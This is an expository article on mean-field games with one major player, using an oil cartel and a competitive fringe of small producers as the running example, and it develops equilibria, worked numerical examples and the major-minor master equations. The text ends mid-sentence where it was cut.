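# Mean-field games with one large player: a dominant oil producer and its many small competitors

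## What is a game between one large player and a continuum of small ones?

A mean-field game with a major player is a mathematical model of a contest between one participant large enough to affect the whole system and many others, each too small to affect it alone. The standard economic example is the oil market. The US Energy Information Administration estimates that OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting countries, produced about 28.0 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, or 35% of the world total. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC on 1 May 2026, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production*. Without it, OPEC's 2025 share would have been 31%, according to The Tribune's *OPEC's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*. Even with that smaller share, OPEC would take about 3% of the world's crude off the market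 by cutting its output by a tenth, and its members know that this moves the price.

Most other producers are in the opposite position. *Who sets the price of oil* (2026), from the American oil industry's trade association, API, describes crude as the product of "thousands of companies" that accept the market price. It adds that no single company or government controls enough supply to set the price. The association has an interest in that view. It may well be right about each government separately, but several acting together might still be able to set the price.

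In the models, the cartel is the major player and the small producers, which economists call the competitive fringe, are the minor players. Treating OPEC as a single decision-maker is a simplification that fits some events poorly. In November 2026, for example, most Gulf members were pumping well below their agreed targets because of the war between the United States and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026).

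### Why the small players form a continuum

Suppose the price falls linearly with total output, $p = \alpha - \beta(q + Q)$, where $q$ is the cartel's output and $Q$ the fringe's. A formula that gives the price at each level of output is called an inverse demand function. If the fringe consists of $N$ equal firms and one of them raises its output by 10%, $Q$ rises by 10% divided by $N$, which is 1% with ten firms and 0.01% with a thousand. The effect shrinks as $N$ grows but is never zero for finite $N$, so a firm that ignores it makes a small mistake.

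In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964), the mathematician Robert Aumann replaced the finite list of participants with a continuum, like the points on a line. Totals then become integrals, and changing a function at one point doesn't change its integral. Each individual therefore has exactly zero influence on the total, but any sizeable group can still affect it.

Treating the fringe as a continuum matters for oil. Many models of the market instead lump the fringe into one "representative" firm that takes the price as given. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona (2025), in *A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms*, object that such a firm is irrational, because it controls the fringe's whole supply and the price depends on that supply. A fringe that acted as one firm would amount to a second cartel. They label the fringe firms by the numbers between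 0 and 1, write the fringe's total supply as $Q = \int_0^1 q_i\,di$, and derive the price-taking that the older models had to assume.

### An ordinary mean-field game

Leave the cartel aside for a moment. In an ordinary mean-field game every player is small, and each responds to the others only through the mean field, meaning the distribution of their states or actions, or an average taken from it. Carmona and Zhu (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, summarise the method in three steps:

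1. Fix a path for the distribution over time.
2. Solve one player's control problem against that path.
3. Find a path that the players' optimal behaviour reproduces.

A small example can go through all three by hand. Let $X_t$ be one oil firm's output at time $t$. The firm chooses the rate $a_t$ at which it expands, random disturbances also push its output about, and so

$$dX_t = a_t\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

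where $W$ is a Wiener process (continuous random noise) and $\sigma$ its strength. Expanding at rate $a$ costs $a^2/2$, and each unit of output costs $c$ to produce. The price is $p(t) = \alpha - \beta\bar{x}(t)$, where $\bar{x}$ is average output across firms. With firms spread over an interval of length one, average and total output are the same number. (The noise could in principle carry output below zero. The example ignores this.)

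Step one picks a path $\bar{x}(t)$ up to some final date $T$, which settles the price path. For step two, define the value function $V(t,x)$: the best expected profit a firm can earn from time $t$ onward if its output is then $x$. When the firm acts optimally, $V$ satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation

$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = (p(t)-c)\,x + \max_a\left\{a\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} - \frac{a^2}{2}\right\} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2}, \qquad V(T,x)=0.$$

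The left side is the rate at which the firm's remaining prospects shrink as the end approaches. The right side is the profit it is earning, plus what it gains by expanding at the best rate, plus a correction for noise. The known value of $V$ lies at the final date, so one solves the equation backward in time. Here the best rate of expansion comes out as

$$a^*(t) = \int_t^T (p(s)-c)\,ds.$$

A firm expands until the cost of one more unit of capacity equals the margin that unit will earn in the time left.

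Step three asks where all this expansion takes the industry. If $m(t,x)$ is the density of firms with output $x$, it obeys the Kolmogorov equation (also called the Fokker-Planck equation)

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(a^* m\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x^2},$$

which runs forward from today's known distribution. The first term carries firms along at the rate they have chosen, and the second spreads them out. The average of $m$ must equal the path $\bar{x}$ picked in step one. This requirement is the consistency condition.

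Numbers show how much work it does. Take $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 1$, $c = 40$, a starting average of 20 and a horizon of two years. Guess first that output stays at 20, so that the price stays at 80. Each firm then sees a margin of 40 for two years and expands so fast that average output reaches 100 and the price falls to zero. The guess defeats itself. Differentiating the condition $\bar{x}'(t) = a^*(t)$ gives $\bar{x}'' = \bar{x} - 60$, and the one path that fits is

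$$\bar{x}(t) = 60 - 40\,\frac{\cosh(2-t)}{\cosh 2}.$$

Output rises from 20 to about 49.4, the price falls from 80 to about 50.6, and every firm that expects this path helps bring it about.

Few games have such a simple solution. In general, the last step is to find a fixed point in a space of probability distributions, and most of the mathematical work is proving that one exists. In oil models, a firm's state is often its remaining reserves, and its action is how much it produces. The price then depends on the average of the firms' actions, so *Mean Field Game Approach to Production and Exploration of Exhaustible Commodities* (2017) classes these models as mean-field games of controls.

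### Where the cartel breaks the scheme

The standard theory assumes, as Carmona and Zhu note, that the players are statistically identical and that the influence of any one of them vanishes as their number grows. The first assumption is easy to loosen. *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Huang, Malhamé and Caines, 2006) allows a finite number of classes of player, each with its own dynamics and starting distribution, so one model could include both shale drillers and deep-water producers. But every class must still grow as the population grows, which rules out treating OPEC as a class with one member.

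The second assumption justifies step one, but it fails for a cartel. Suppose the price in the example is really $130 - q - \bar{x}$ and the cartel steadily produces $q = 30$, so the price is $100 - \bar{x}$, as before. If the cartel took the price path as fixed, as each small firm rightly does, it would conclude that its own output has no effect on the price.

Fixing only the fringe's path is better, but it can still mislead. Suppose the cartel cuts its output by 10 at the outset and the fringe expects the cut to last. If the fringe's path were fixed, the price would be 10 higher for the whole two years. But higher margins make the small firms expand faster, so their output ends at about 56.7 instead of 49.4, and the final price is only 2.7 higher than without the cut. Because the major player can move the mean field in this way, Carmona and Zhu let it control the distribution's path in its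 own problem, while each minor player still takes that path as given.

In the example, each firm's noise is independent, so the disturbances cancel across the continuum and the average follows a definite curve. A shock to the major player affects every firm at once, so it does not average out. The effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, which EIA says lowered Gulf production and disrupted the oil market, is a shock of this kind, and adding another thousand small producers would not have averaged it away. With a major player, the path in step one therefore has to be random, because it depends on what has happened to the major player so far.

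### What counts as a solution

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by deviating alone. With a continuum of players, this condition need only hold for almost every player, since a set of players of total size zero affects nothing. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a margin $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone.

Approximate equilibrium connects the continuum to real markets, which have finitely many firms. Finding an exact equilibrium among $N$ firms requires solving a system of coupled HJB equations, which becomes unmanageable for large $N$. The usual approach is to solve the limiting game, assign its strategies to the $N$ actual firms, and prove that the resulting $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. *On mean field games models for exhaustible commodities trade* (2018) studies this approximation for producers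 with finite reserves. When there is a major player, the proof must also bound what that player could gain by deviating. Carmona and Zhu prove the result for both the major player and the small ones.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the others respond. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona define it for the oil market in two stages. First, they find the Nash equilibria among the fringe firms for each extraction plan $q^c$ the cartel might announce, holding that plan fixed. The cartel then chooses the plan that gives it the highest payoff, given the fringe's response. This definition works well when the fringe has a unique response to each plan. If several responses are equally good for the fringe, the definition must also specify which one occurs, and the leader may be unable to enforce that choice.

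The outcome also depends on what the players can condition their actions on. An open-loop strategy fixes actions as a function of time and any noise the player observes, while a feedback strategy makes them depend on the current state. A minor player's choice between the two hardly affects anyone else, because a lone deviation changes nothing that others could react to. The cartel's choices can depend on which kind of strategy is used. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, the cartel takes the fringe's expansion plans as fixed when it considers the cut of 10, so it expects the full rise of 10. If the small firms follow feedback rules that respond to the cartel's current output, it has to allow for the reaction those rules prescribe. As a Stackelberg leader, it allows for the fringe's best response to its whole plan and expects the rise to shrink from 10 to 2.7.

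### From voters to oil producers

Models that mix large and small players came before models with only small ones. John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley analysed votes in which a few large voters face what they called an "ocean" of small ones, and Aumann recalled getting the idea of a continuum from their article, in a passage quoted in HET Website's *The Continuum Economy*. Aumann left out the large players to study perfect competition. He proved that in a market with a continuum of traders, the core (the allocations that no group of traders can improve on by trading among themselves) is the same as the set of outcomes of competitive pricing. He also suggested that many real markets would need a mixed model, with some traders as points in a continuum and others individually significant.

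Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, took up the suggestion and found, oddly, that if two large traders are of the same type, the core is again the competitive outcome, so their size gives them no advantage. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* explains this with a hundred-room hotel and a three-room hotel of equal quality. Whenever the big hotel charges more, the small one can drop its own guests and lure three of the big hotel's with a better offer. That is enough to exclude the arrangement from the core, even though the big hotel could take in the guests the small one dropped. The result therefore has little bearing on OPEC, and oil economists mostly work with Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. They did keep the market structure, and Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona model their cartel and fringe on the mixed market in Shitovitz's 1974 follow-up paper.

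Aumann's traders exchange goods rather than play a game in the usual sense. *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extended Nash equilibrium to a continuum of players and showed that an equilibrium without randomised strategies exists under a restriction on payoffs. It is enough that each player's payoff depends on the others' actions only through their integrals, as a firm's profit does when the price depends on total output.

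Most of this theory was static. In 1988 the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal studied large games that unfold over time, but it was not until the 2000s that two groups independently developed the continuous-time version. Huang and colleagues came from control engineering and borrowed from the statistical physics of large particle systems, which tracks a typical particle in the average field of all the others. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions derived the same pair of equations, one running backward in time and one forward, and gave mean-field games their name. With Olivier Guéant, they soon applied the theory to producers of exhaustible resources such as oil.

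Oil economists had meanwhile arrived at the mixed structure separately. In 1976 Stephen Salant modelled a cartel alongside a competitive fringe. He divided the fringe's fixed reserves among more and more firms, which in the limit gives one large player and a continuum of small ones. The two lines of work could be combined once mean-field theory included a large player. Minyi Huang added one in 2010, in a linear-quadratic game (linear dynamics, quadratic costs) where one player's influence persists however many others join.

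## How is the price set when one producer is large and the rest are small?

Strip away time, noise and reserves, and what remains is a market that opens once. Each producer picks an output, and the price settles where buyers take the total. Let $D(p)$ be the quantity that buyers want at price $p$. The inverse demand function is

$$p = 100 - q - Q,$$

where $q$ is the cartel's output and $Q$ the fringe's. The cartel can produce any amount at a marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) of 10.

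Number the fringe firms by the points of an interval of length one. Firm $i$ pays $20q_i + q_i^2/2$ to produce $q_i$, so its marginal cost is $20 + q_i$. No single firm can move the price, so each expands until one more unit would cost what it sells for, at $q_i = p - 20$. Below a price of 20 it produces nothing. Adding up the firms gives the fringe's supply function,

$$S(p) = \int_0^1 q_i\,di = \max(p - 20,\ 0).$$

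The firms in this example are identical, but they don't have to be. A fringe with both cheap and expensive wells has a supply function of a different shape, and in a single period that function is all the cartel needs to know about the fringe.

The price that the firms respond to depends in turn on what they produce. Putting the price equation into the supply function gives $Q = 80 - q - Q$, or

$$Q = \frac{80 - q}{2}.$$

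This is the simplest form of the consistency condition, and it implies that each extra unit the cartel produces reduces the fringe's output by half a unit.

### Freezing the fringe or steering it

Suppose everyone chooses at once. The cartel expects some value of $Q$ and assumes its own choice won't change it. Its profit is $(90 - Q - q)\,q$, which is largest at $q = (90 - Q)/2$. Combining this with the fringe's condition gives the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, $q = 33.3$ and $Q = 23.3$. The price is 43.3 and the cartel earns 1,111.

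Now suppose the fringe sees the cartel's output before choosing its own. The cartel can substitute the fringe's response into the price, which becomes

$$p = 100 - q - \frac{80-q}{2} = 60 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

The cartel's profit is then $(50 - q/2)\,q$, which is largest at $q = 50$. The fringe produces 15, the price is 35 and the cartel earns 1,250.

We say that a cartel freezes the fringe's total if it takes $Q$ as given, and steers it if it allows for the fringe's response. Anyone modeling one large player among many small ones has to choose between these assumptions, and in dynamic models it is often harder than it is here to see which one applies.

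A cartel that accounts for its rivals' response charges less than one that treats their output as fixed, because it loses less revenue when it expands. At an output of 33.3, one more unit sells for $43.3 and costs $10 to produce, a gain of $33.3. If the fringe's total output is fixed, the extra unit lowers the price by $1 on all 33.3 units the cartel already sells, and this loss cancels the gain exactly. But if the fringe responds, it cuts its output by half a unit, so the price falls by only $0.50 and the cartel loses $16.7. Expansion is therefore profitable until output reaches 50, where the margin of $25 equals the loss of $0.50 on each of 50 units.

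| | Cartel output | Fringe output | Price | Cartel profit | Fringe profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel also takes the price as given | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cartel steers the fringe | 50 | 15 | 35 | 1,250 | 112.5 |
| Cartel freezes the fringe | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 1,111 | 272 |
| No fringe | 45 | none | 55 | 2,025 | none |

Compared with freezing, steering helps the cartel and buyers at the fringe's expense and wastes less on production. Under freezing, the fringe's last barrel costs 43.3 to produce, 33.3 more than the 10 it would have cost the cartel. Under steering, the difference is 25. A steering cartel even produces more than it would with no rivals. The fringe reduces demand for the cartel's oil at high prices, but it also halves the amount by which each extra barrel from the cartel lowers the price.

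### The classical dominant-firm model

Economists worked out the steering version long before there were mean-field games. Schenzler, Siegfried and Thweatt (1992), in *The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model*, trace it to a seminar that Karl Forchheimer gave in 1906. His large firm maximises profit on its residual demand, which is what remains of market demand once the fringe has supplied its part:

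$$R(p) = D(p) - S(p).$$

George Stigler gave the model its textbook form in 1940. In the example, $R(p) = 120 - 2p$ for prices between 20 and 60. Above 60 the fringe serves the whole market, and below 20 it has left and the cartel faces all of demand. Solving $q = 120 - 2p$ for the price gives $p = 60 - q/2$, the same line as before, so the textbook method and the steering calculation are the same thing. (To push the fringe out altogether, the cartel would have to produce 80 at a price of 20, for a profit of only 800.)

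The numbers depend on straight lines, but the comparison doesn't. Tasnádi (2010), in *Quantity-setting games with a dominant firm*, writes the large firm's condition for general demand and cost functions. With $c$ for its marginal cost at the chosen output, the condition rearranges to

$$p - c = \frac{q}{|D'(p)| + S'(p)},$$

where a prime marks the rate of change with price. Freezing the fringe gives $p - c = q/|D'(p)|$. The whole difference is the term $S'(p)$, the rate at which the fringe adds output as the price rises. In the example $|D'|$ and $S'$ are both 1, so the margins are $50/2 = 25$ and $33.3/1 = 33.3$. If the fringe can't change its output within the period, $S'$ is zero and the two calculations agree. A cartel deciding what to pump next week can therefore freeze its rivals' output without much error, but over a period long enough for them to drill new wells it can't.

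The textbook diagram doesn't show the order of moves, but the model assumes that the large firm moves first. Von der Fehr (2010), in *Leader, Or Just Dominant?*, points out that the fringe can respond in the assumed way only if it observes the large firm's output, or at least the resulting price. The large firm must also stick to its choice. In the example, once the fringe has settled on 15, the cartel could raise the price to 47.5 and its own profit to 1,406 by cutting its output from 50 to 37.5. If the fringe expected this cut, it would produce more than 15.

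Von der Fehr concludes that the simultaneous version is often more sensible, and that having the large firm move first suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building capacity. That seems right as a default. It means that the large firm's advantage in the textbook model comes from both its size and its ability to commit, which the usual diagram doesn't separate.

Tasnádi examines whether the order of moves can emerge from the market itself by letting firms choose when to set their output. In equilibrium, at most one firm waits, so the large firm doesn't become the sole leader. Sadanand and Sadanand had obtained a large leader in 1996, but they assumed uncertain demand and a continuum of small firms. Tasnádi's result suggests that their finding depended on both assumptions.

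Von der Fehr describes the difference between the two versions as one of degree, since in both the price lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. With demand $P = 1 - X$, where $X$ is total output, and rising marginal costs for both sides, the price gap between the versions can be small. It never exceeds about 7% when the large firm's marginal cost equals its output. In the example above the gap is 24%, because the cartel can expand at a constant cost of 10 and steering gives it a reason to do so.

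The gap matters more when market power is inferred from market shares. In von der Fehr's figures, again with the large firm's marginal cost equal to its output, a price 10% above the competitive level corresponds to a share of 12.5% for the large firm if all firms choose at once, and 34.7% if it leads. The same formulas imply that a firm with 34.7% of the market, about the same as OPEC's share of world crude in 2025, raises the price by about 20% if it takes the fringe's output as given, twice as much as if it leads. The cost assumptions are far too stylised for these markups to serve as estimates for oil, but the markups show that a cartel's share alone isn't enough to work out how much it raises the price.

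### Why the fringe can't be a single price-taker

The representative firm that Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona criticise would here have the fringe's whole cost function, $20Q + Q^2/2$, which gives the same result, $Q = p - 20$. Using this firm to add up many firms' decisions is harmless, but treating it as a player in the game causes problems.

In the simultaneous equilibrium, the cartel produces 33.3, the representative firm produces 23.3, and the price is 43.3. The firm earns 272. If it cut its output to 15.6, the price would rise to 51.1 and it would earn 363, a third more. It doesn't do so only because the model assumes it ignores its own effect on the price. If it takes that effect into account, the equilibrium moves to outputs of 38 for the cartel and 14 for the firm, at a price of 48.

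Splitting the fringe shrinks the mistake. Let there be $N$ equal firms, each with cost $20x + Nx^2/2$ for an output of $x$, so that together they can produce as cheaply as before. If all the others stay at their price-taking outputs, one firm that takes account of its own effect on the price can raise its profit by the fraction

$$\frac{1}{N(N+2)}.$$

That is a third for one firm, 0.8% for ten and about 0.01% for a hundred. Price-taking is thus an approximate equilibrium when there are many firms, but it is exact only in a continuum, where a single firm has no effect on the price to ignore.

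The cartel's choice between freezing and steering matters no less when there are more small firms. Suppose the fringe firms take account of their own effect on the price. With one such firm, the price is 48.0 if all choose at once and 41.7 if the cartel leads. With ten, the prices are 44.1 and 36.0, and with a hundred they are 43.4 and 35.1. Both prices approach their continuum values, and the gap between them grows from 6.3 to 8.3.

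Von der Fehr proves convergence for both orders of moves, assuming identical fringe firms and linear demand. Tasnádi proves it when the large firm moves first. His proof allows the $n$ small firms to differ, as long as each one's share of fringe supply shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

A representative firm causes a further problem when its marginal cost is constant, as in many models of oil extraction. Suppose each unit costs the firm 20 to produce. A price-taking firm wants to sell an unlimited amount at any price above 20 and nothing at any price below it. At 20, the firm is indifferent between all amounts, and modellers typically pick the one that clears the market. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona object that a firm which ignores its effect on the price has no reason to choose that amount.

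With many independent firms of limited capacity, equilibrium can determine their total output. If the total were too low, the price would exceed 20 and every firm with spare capacity would want to produce more. If it were too high, the price would be below 20 and every active firm would want to stop. In equilibrium, the total must therefore put the price at 20, but how the firms divide it among themselves is not determined.

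Even a large number of small firms may not behave like price-takers once the game lasts longer than one period. *On price taking behavior in a nonrenewable resource cartel–fringe game* (Benchekroun and Withagen, 2012) studies a cartel and a fringe that draw down finite reserves. When producers can condition their output on the remaining reserves, adding more fringe firms does not bring the equilibrium closer and closer to the one with a price-taking fringe. A dynamic model that assumes price-taking therefore needs a justification other than the one-period limit.

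### One price for all, or a price for each producer

So far every barrel has sold at the same price. Much of the mean-field work on energy uses a different convention, in which each producer's price falls with its own output. Chan and Sircar (2014), in *Bertrand & Cournot Mean Field Games*, set the price that a small producer receives at

$$P(q,\bar q) = 1 - q - \varepsilon\,\bar q,$$

where $q$ is now the small producer's own output, $\bar q$ is the average output of all producers, and $\varepsilon$ measures how easily buyers can switch between their goods. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the margin in an approximate equilibrium.) At $\varepsilon = 0$ each producer is a monopolist in a market of its own. A producer with marginal cost $s$ maximises $q(1 - q - \varepsilon\bar q - s)$ and chooses $q = (1 - s - \varepsilon\bar q)/2$. Averaging over producers, with $\bar s$ for the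 average marginal cost, gives

$$\bar q = \frac{1-\bar s}{2+\varepsilon}.$$

Such a producer takes the average as given but is not a price-taker, since it can still raise its own price by selling less.

The two conventions can lead to identical decisions. Go back to the example and suppose that a fringe firm has a constant cost of 20 a unit but receives $p - q_i/2$ for each unit, where $p = 100 - q - Q$ as before. Its profit is

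$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}q_i\right)q_i - 20q_i \;=\; p\,q_i - \left(20q_i + \tfrac{1}{2}q_i^2\right),$$

which is exactly the profit of a price-taking firm with rising costs. The fringe's response to the cartel is therefore the same, and so are the freezing and steering outputs, provided the cartel still receives $p$.

Price relates to cost differently under the two conventions, though. When the cartel steers, a price-taking fringe firm sells 15 units at 35, and its last unit costs 35 to produce. A firm with its own product sells 15 units at 27.5, and each unit costs 20 to produce. Each firm makes a profit of 112.5. Results about output carry over from one convention to the other, but results about margins or a single oil price do not.

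The conventions also differ when firms set prices instead of quantities. Chan and Sircar show that with differentiated goods, setting prices or quantities leads to the same outcome in a continuum of firms, and that with $N$ firms the two outcomes differ by order $1/N$. With identical goods, a firm that slightly undercuts its rivals takes all their customers, and competition typically drives prices down to cost.

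Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona's single price suits crude oil better than the own-output version does. Graewe, Horst and Sircar (2021), in *A Maximum Principle approach to deterministic Mean Field Games of Control*, apply the own-output version to oil producers because, they argue, buyers keep some "residual loyalty" to individual suppliers. Crude prices do differ by grade and location, but a small producer that doubles its output doesn't push down the price of its own barrels while leaving its neighbour's almost unchanged. The own-output version fits better in another of Chan and Sircar's examples, an energy market where oil, coal and natural gas compete and buyers can't always substitute one for another.

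## Which equations tie the large player's value to the distribution of the small players?

To plan over several years, the cartel needs to know the fringe's current supply function and predict how the fringe will change. Wells run dry and firms drill new ones, and the pace of both depends on what the firms expect the cartel to do.

### The game with N small players

Carmona and Zhu give each player a state that moves over time, such as its capacity or its remaining reserves. Write $X^0_t$ for the major player's state and $X^1_t, \dots, X^N_t$ for the states of the minor players. With noise of constant strength, the states follow

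$$dX^0_t = b_0(t, X^0_t, \mu^N_t, a^0_t)\,dt + \sigma_0\,dW^0_t,$$

$$dX^i_t = b(t, X^i_t, \mu^N_t, X^0_t, a^i_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW^i_t.$$

Here $a^0_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the players' actions, the functions $b_0$ and $b$ turn actions into movement, and the Wiener processes $W^0, W^1, \dots, W^N$ are independent. The object $\mu^N_t$ is the empirical distribution of the minor players,

$$\mu^N_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \delta_{X^i_t},$$

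where $\delta_x$ is a unit of mass placed at the point $x$. It records how many firms are in each state but not which firms they are.

Carmona and Zhu let the players minimise costs. With the signs reversed, so that everyone maximises profit, the major player's payoff is

$$J^0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T F_0(t, X^0_t, \mu^N_t, a^0_t)\,dt + G_0(X^0_T, \mu^N_T)\right],$$

and minor player $i$'s is

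$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T F(t, X^i_t, \mu^N_t, X^0_t, a^i_t)\,dt + G(X^i_T, \mu^N_T, X^0_T)\right].$$

The players differ in size only in how their states enter these formulas. A minor player's state affects the others through $\mu^N$, where it has weight $1/N$. The major player's state appears directly in everyone's formulas, and its weight does not depend on $N$.

The earlier example of firms that expand their output fits this form. The state $X^i$ is a firm's output and $a^i$ is the rate at which it expands, so $b = a^i$. The price is $130 - X^0 - \bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the fringe's average output, and a firm earns $(130 - X^0 - \bar{x} - 40)X^i - (a^i)^2/2$ per unit of time. The cartel affects its rivals' profits through the price but doesn't directly change their output.

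### Why the distribution stays random

Suppose the cartel aims for a steady output of 30, but disturbances of strength $\sigma_0 = 10$ push it off course and it does nothing to correct them. With a horizon of two years, a small firm in the continuum does best by following the rule

$$a_t = (90 - X^0_t - \bar{x}_t)\,\tanh(2-t).$$

The bracket is the current margin, price minus cost. The factor $\tanh(2-t)$ starts at 0.96 and falls to zero, because extra capacity is worth less as the end approaches.

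Suppose $N$ firms follow this rule, each with its own disturbances, also of strength 10. If the firms' disturbances were the only noise, the fringe's average output at the end would have a standard deviation of about 1 with a hundred firms and 0.1 with ten thousand. The cartel's disturbances alone give that average a standard deviation of 6.0 for any number of firms, because all the firms respond to them in the same direction.

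Carmona and Zhu explain the limit with a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. The minor players are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names changes no probability. For an infinite sequence of exchangeable random variables, the empirical distribution converges to the distribution of one of them conditional on some shared information. In this game the natural candidate is the history of the major player's noise. Writing $\mathcal{F}^0_t$ for the history of $W^0$ up to time $t$, the limit is

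$$\mu_t = \mathcal{L}(X_t \mid \mathcal{F}^0_t),$$

the conditional distribution of a representative minor player's state.

The consistency condition has to hold separately for each history of the cartel's shocks, because without this conditioning the formula would describe a fringe that never exists. Suppose the cartel settles at the outset on an output of either 20 or 40, with equal probability, and keeps to it. The fringe's average output ends at 56.7 if the cartel produces 20 and at 42.0 if it produces 40. The unconditional average is 49.4, which the fringe reaches in neither case.

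The limiting distribution is random but moves smoothly. A shock to the cartel's output changes the rate at which firms expand, and their average output changes only as that expansion accumulates. But a war that shut down the wells of both the cartel and the fringe would move the distribution at once. *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (Meynard, 2026) allows for such shared shocks and lets them be correlated with the major player's own shocks.

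### Two values and a derivative

In an ordinary mean-field game a firm's value depends only on the time and its own state. Once the distribution is random, each value must also depend on where the major player and the distribution have got to:

- $V^0(t, x_0, \mu)$ is the best expected payoff of the major player from time $t$ on, when its state is $x_0$ and the distribution of minor players is $\mu$.
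- $V(t, x_0, x, \mu)$ is the best expected payoff of a minor player in state $x$ in the same situation.

The major player's value doesn't depend on any particular $x$, because no single minor player matters to it.

An equation for these values needs a derivative with respect to a distribution. Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta (2018), in *Remarks on Nash equilibria in mean field game models*, define it in two steps. For a function $U(\mu)$, the first step finds $\frac{\delta U}{\delta\mu}(\mu, y)$, which measures the effect of adding a little mass at the point $y$ and satisfies

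$$U(\mu') - U(\mu) = \int_0^1\!\!\int \frac{\delta U}{\delta \mu}\big((1-s)\mu + s\mu',\, y\big)\,(\mu'-\mu)(dy)\,ds.$$

The second step differentiates this in $y$:

$$D_\mu U(\mu, y) = \frac{\partial}{\partial y}\frac{\delta U}{\delta\mu}(\mu, y).$$

The derivative $D_\mu U$ measures the effect of moving mass that is already at $y$. If $U$ is the average of the distribution, $D_\mu U = 1$ everywhere, since moving any firm up by one unit has the same effect on the average. If $U$ is the average of the squares, $D_\mu U = 2y$, since moving a firm up slightly has a greater effect when its $y$ is larger.

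With $N$ firms, moving the one at $y$ by a small amount $h$ changes $U$ by about $h\,D_\mu U(\mu, y)/N$. The change from one firm is negligible, but if all $N$ firms move at once, the sum of their changes approaches an integral over the distribution as $N$ grows.

### The pair of master equations

Lasry and Lions (2018), in *Mean-field games with a major player*, introduced the system that ties the two values together. Delarue and Mou (2025), in *Major-minor mean field games*, write it for players who control their own drift, so that $b_0 = a^0$ and $b = a$. Each player's payoff splits into a part that depends on the states, $f^0(x_0,\mu)$ or $f(x_0, x, \mu)$, and a cost of acting, $L^0(x_0,a)$ or $L(x,a)$. Define

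$$H^0(x_0,p) = \max_a\{a p - L^0(x_0,a)\}, \qquad H(x,p) = \max_a\{a p - L(x,a)\},$$

and let $a^{0*}$ and $a^*$ be the actions that attain these maxima when $p$ is $\partial V^0/\partial x_0$ and $\partial V/\partial x$ respectively. With one-dimensional states, profits in place of costs and minor players' noise of strength $\sigma$, the major player's equation is

$$\frac{\partial V^0}{\partial t} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 V^0}{\partial x_0^2} + H^0\Big(x_0, \frac{\partial V^0}{\partial x_0}\Big) + f^0(x_0,\mu) + \int\Big\{a^*(y)\,D_\mu V^0(y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial}{\partial y} D_\mu V^0(y)\Big\}\mu(dy) = 0,$$

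and the minor player's is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2} + H\Big(x,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\Big) + f(x_0,x,\mu) + a^{0*}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_0} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x_0^2} + \int\Big\{a^*(y)\,D_\mu V(y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial}{\partial y} D_\mu V(y)\Big\}\mu(dy) = 0.$$

At the final date, $V^0$ and $V$ equal the terminal payoffs. We write $a^*(y)$ for $a^*(t,x_0,y,\mu)$, the drift that a minor player in state $y$ chooses.

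The first four terms of the major player's equation, for time, noise, action and current profit, make up an ordinary HJB equation. The integral adds the effect of the small firms' movement on the cartel's value. Each small firm moves at its chosen rate $a^*(y)$, and $D_\mu V^0(y)$ is the value to the cartel of each unit of that movement. The last part of the integral accounts for how the firms' independent noise affects the cartel's value by spreading the firms out, as it does in the Kolmogorov equation.

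The minor player's equation starts with the same four terms, written for its own state. The next two terms describe the major player's movement, one for its drift at the rate $a^{0*}$ and the other for its noise. The integral accounts for the movement of all the other minor players. Dropping every term that involves $x_0$ leaves the master equation of an ordinary mean-field game.

The major player's equation depends on $V$ only through $a^*$, which depends on $\partial V/\partial x$, the value to a small firm of a little more capacity. Similarly, the minor player's equation depends on $V^0$ only through $a^{0*}$, which depends on $\partial V^0/\partial x_0$. Neither player therefore needs to know the other's total earnings.

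The cartel can't choose what the fringe does, so the major player's equation has no maximisation over $a^*$. But $a^*$ depends on the cartel's state $x_0$, so the cartel can change how fast the small firms move from then on by changing its state. In equilibrium it takes their rule as given and accounts for how they will respond under that rule. *An Alternative Approach to Mean Field Game with Major and Minor Players* (2016) sets up the major player's problem the same way, holding the small players' feedback function fixed while their distribution responds.

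Cardaliaguet and colleagues check that a smooth solution of the two equations really gives a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the cartel uses some other rule $a^0$ while the fringe keeps to $a^*$. Along the resulting path, the profit the cartel earns plus the expected change in $V^0$ comes to

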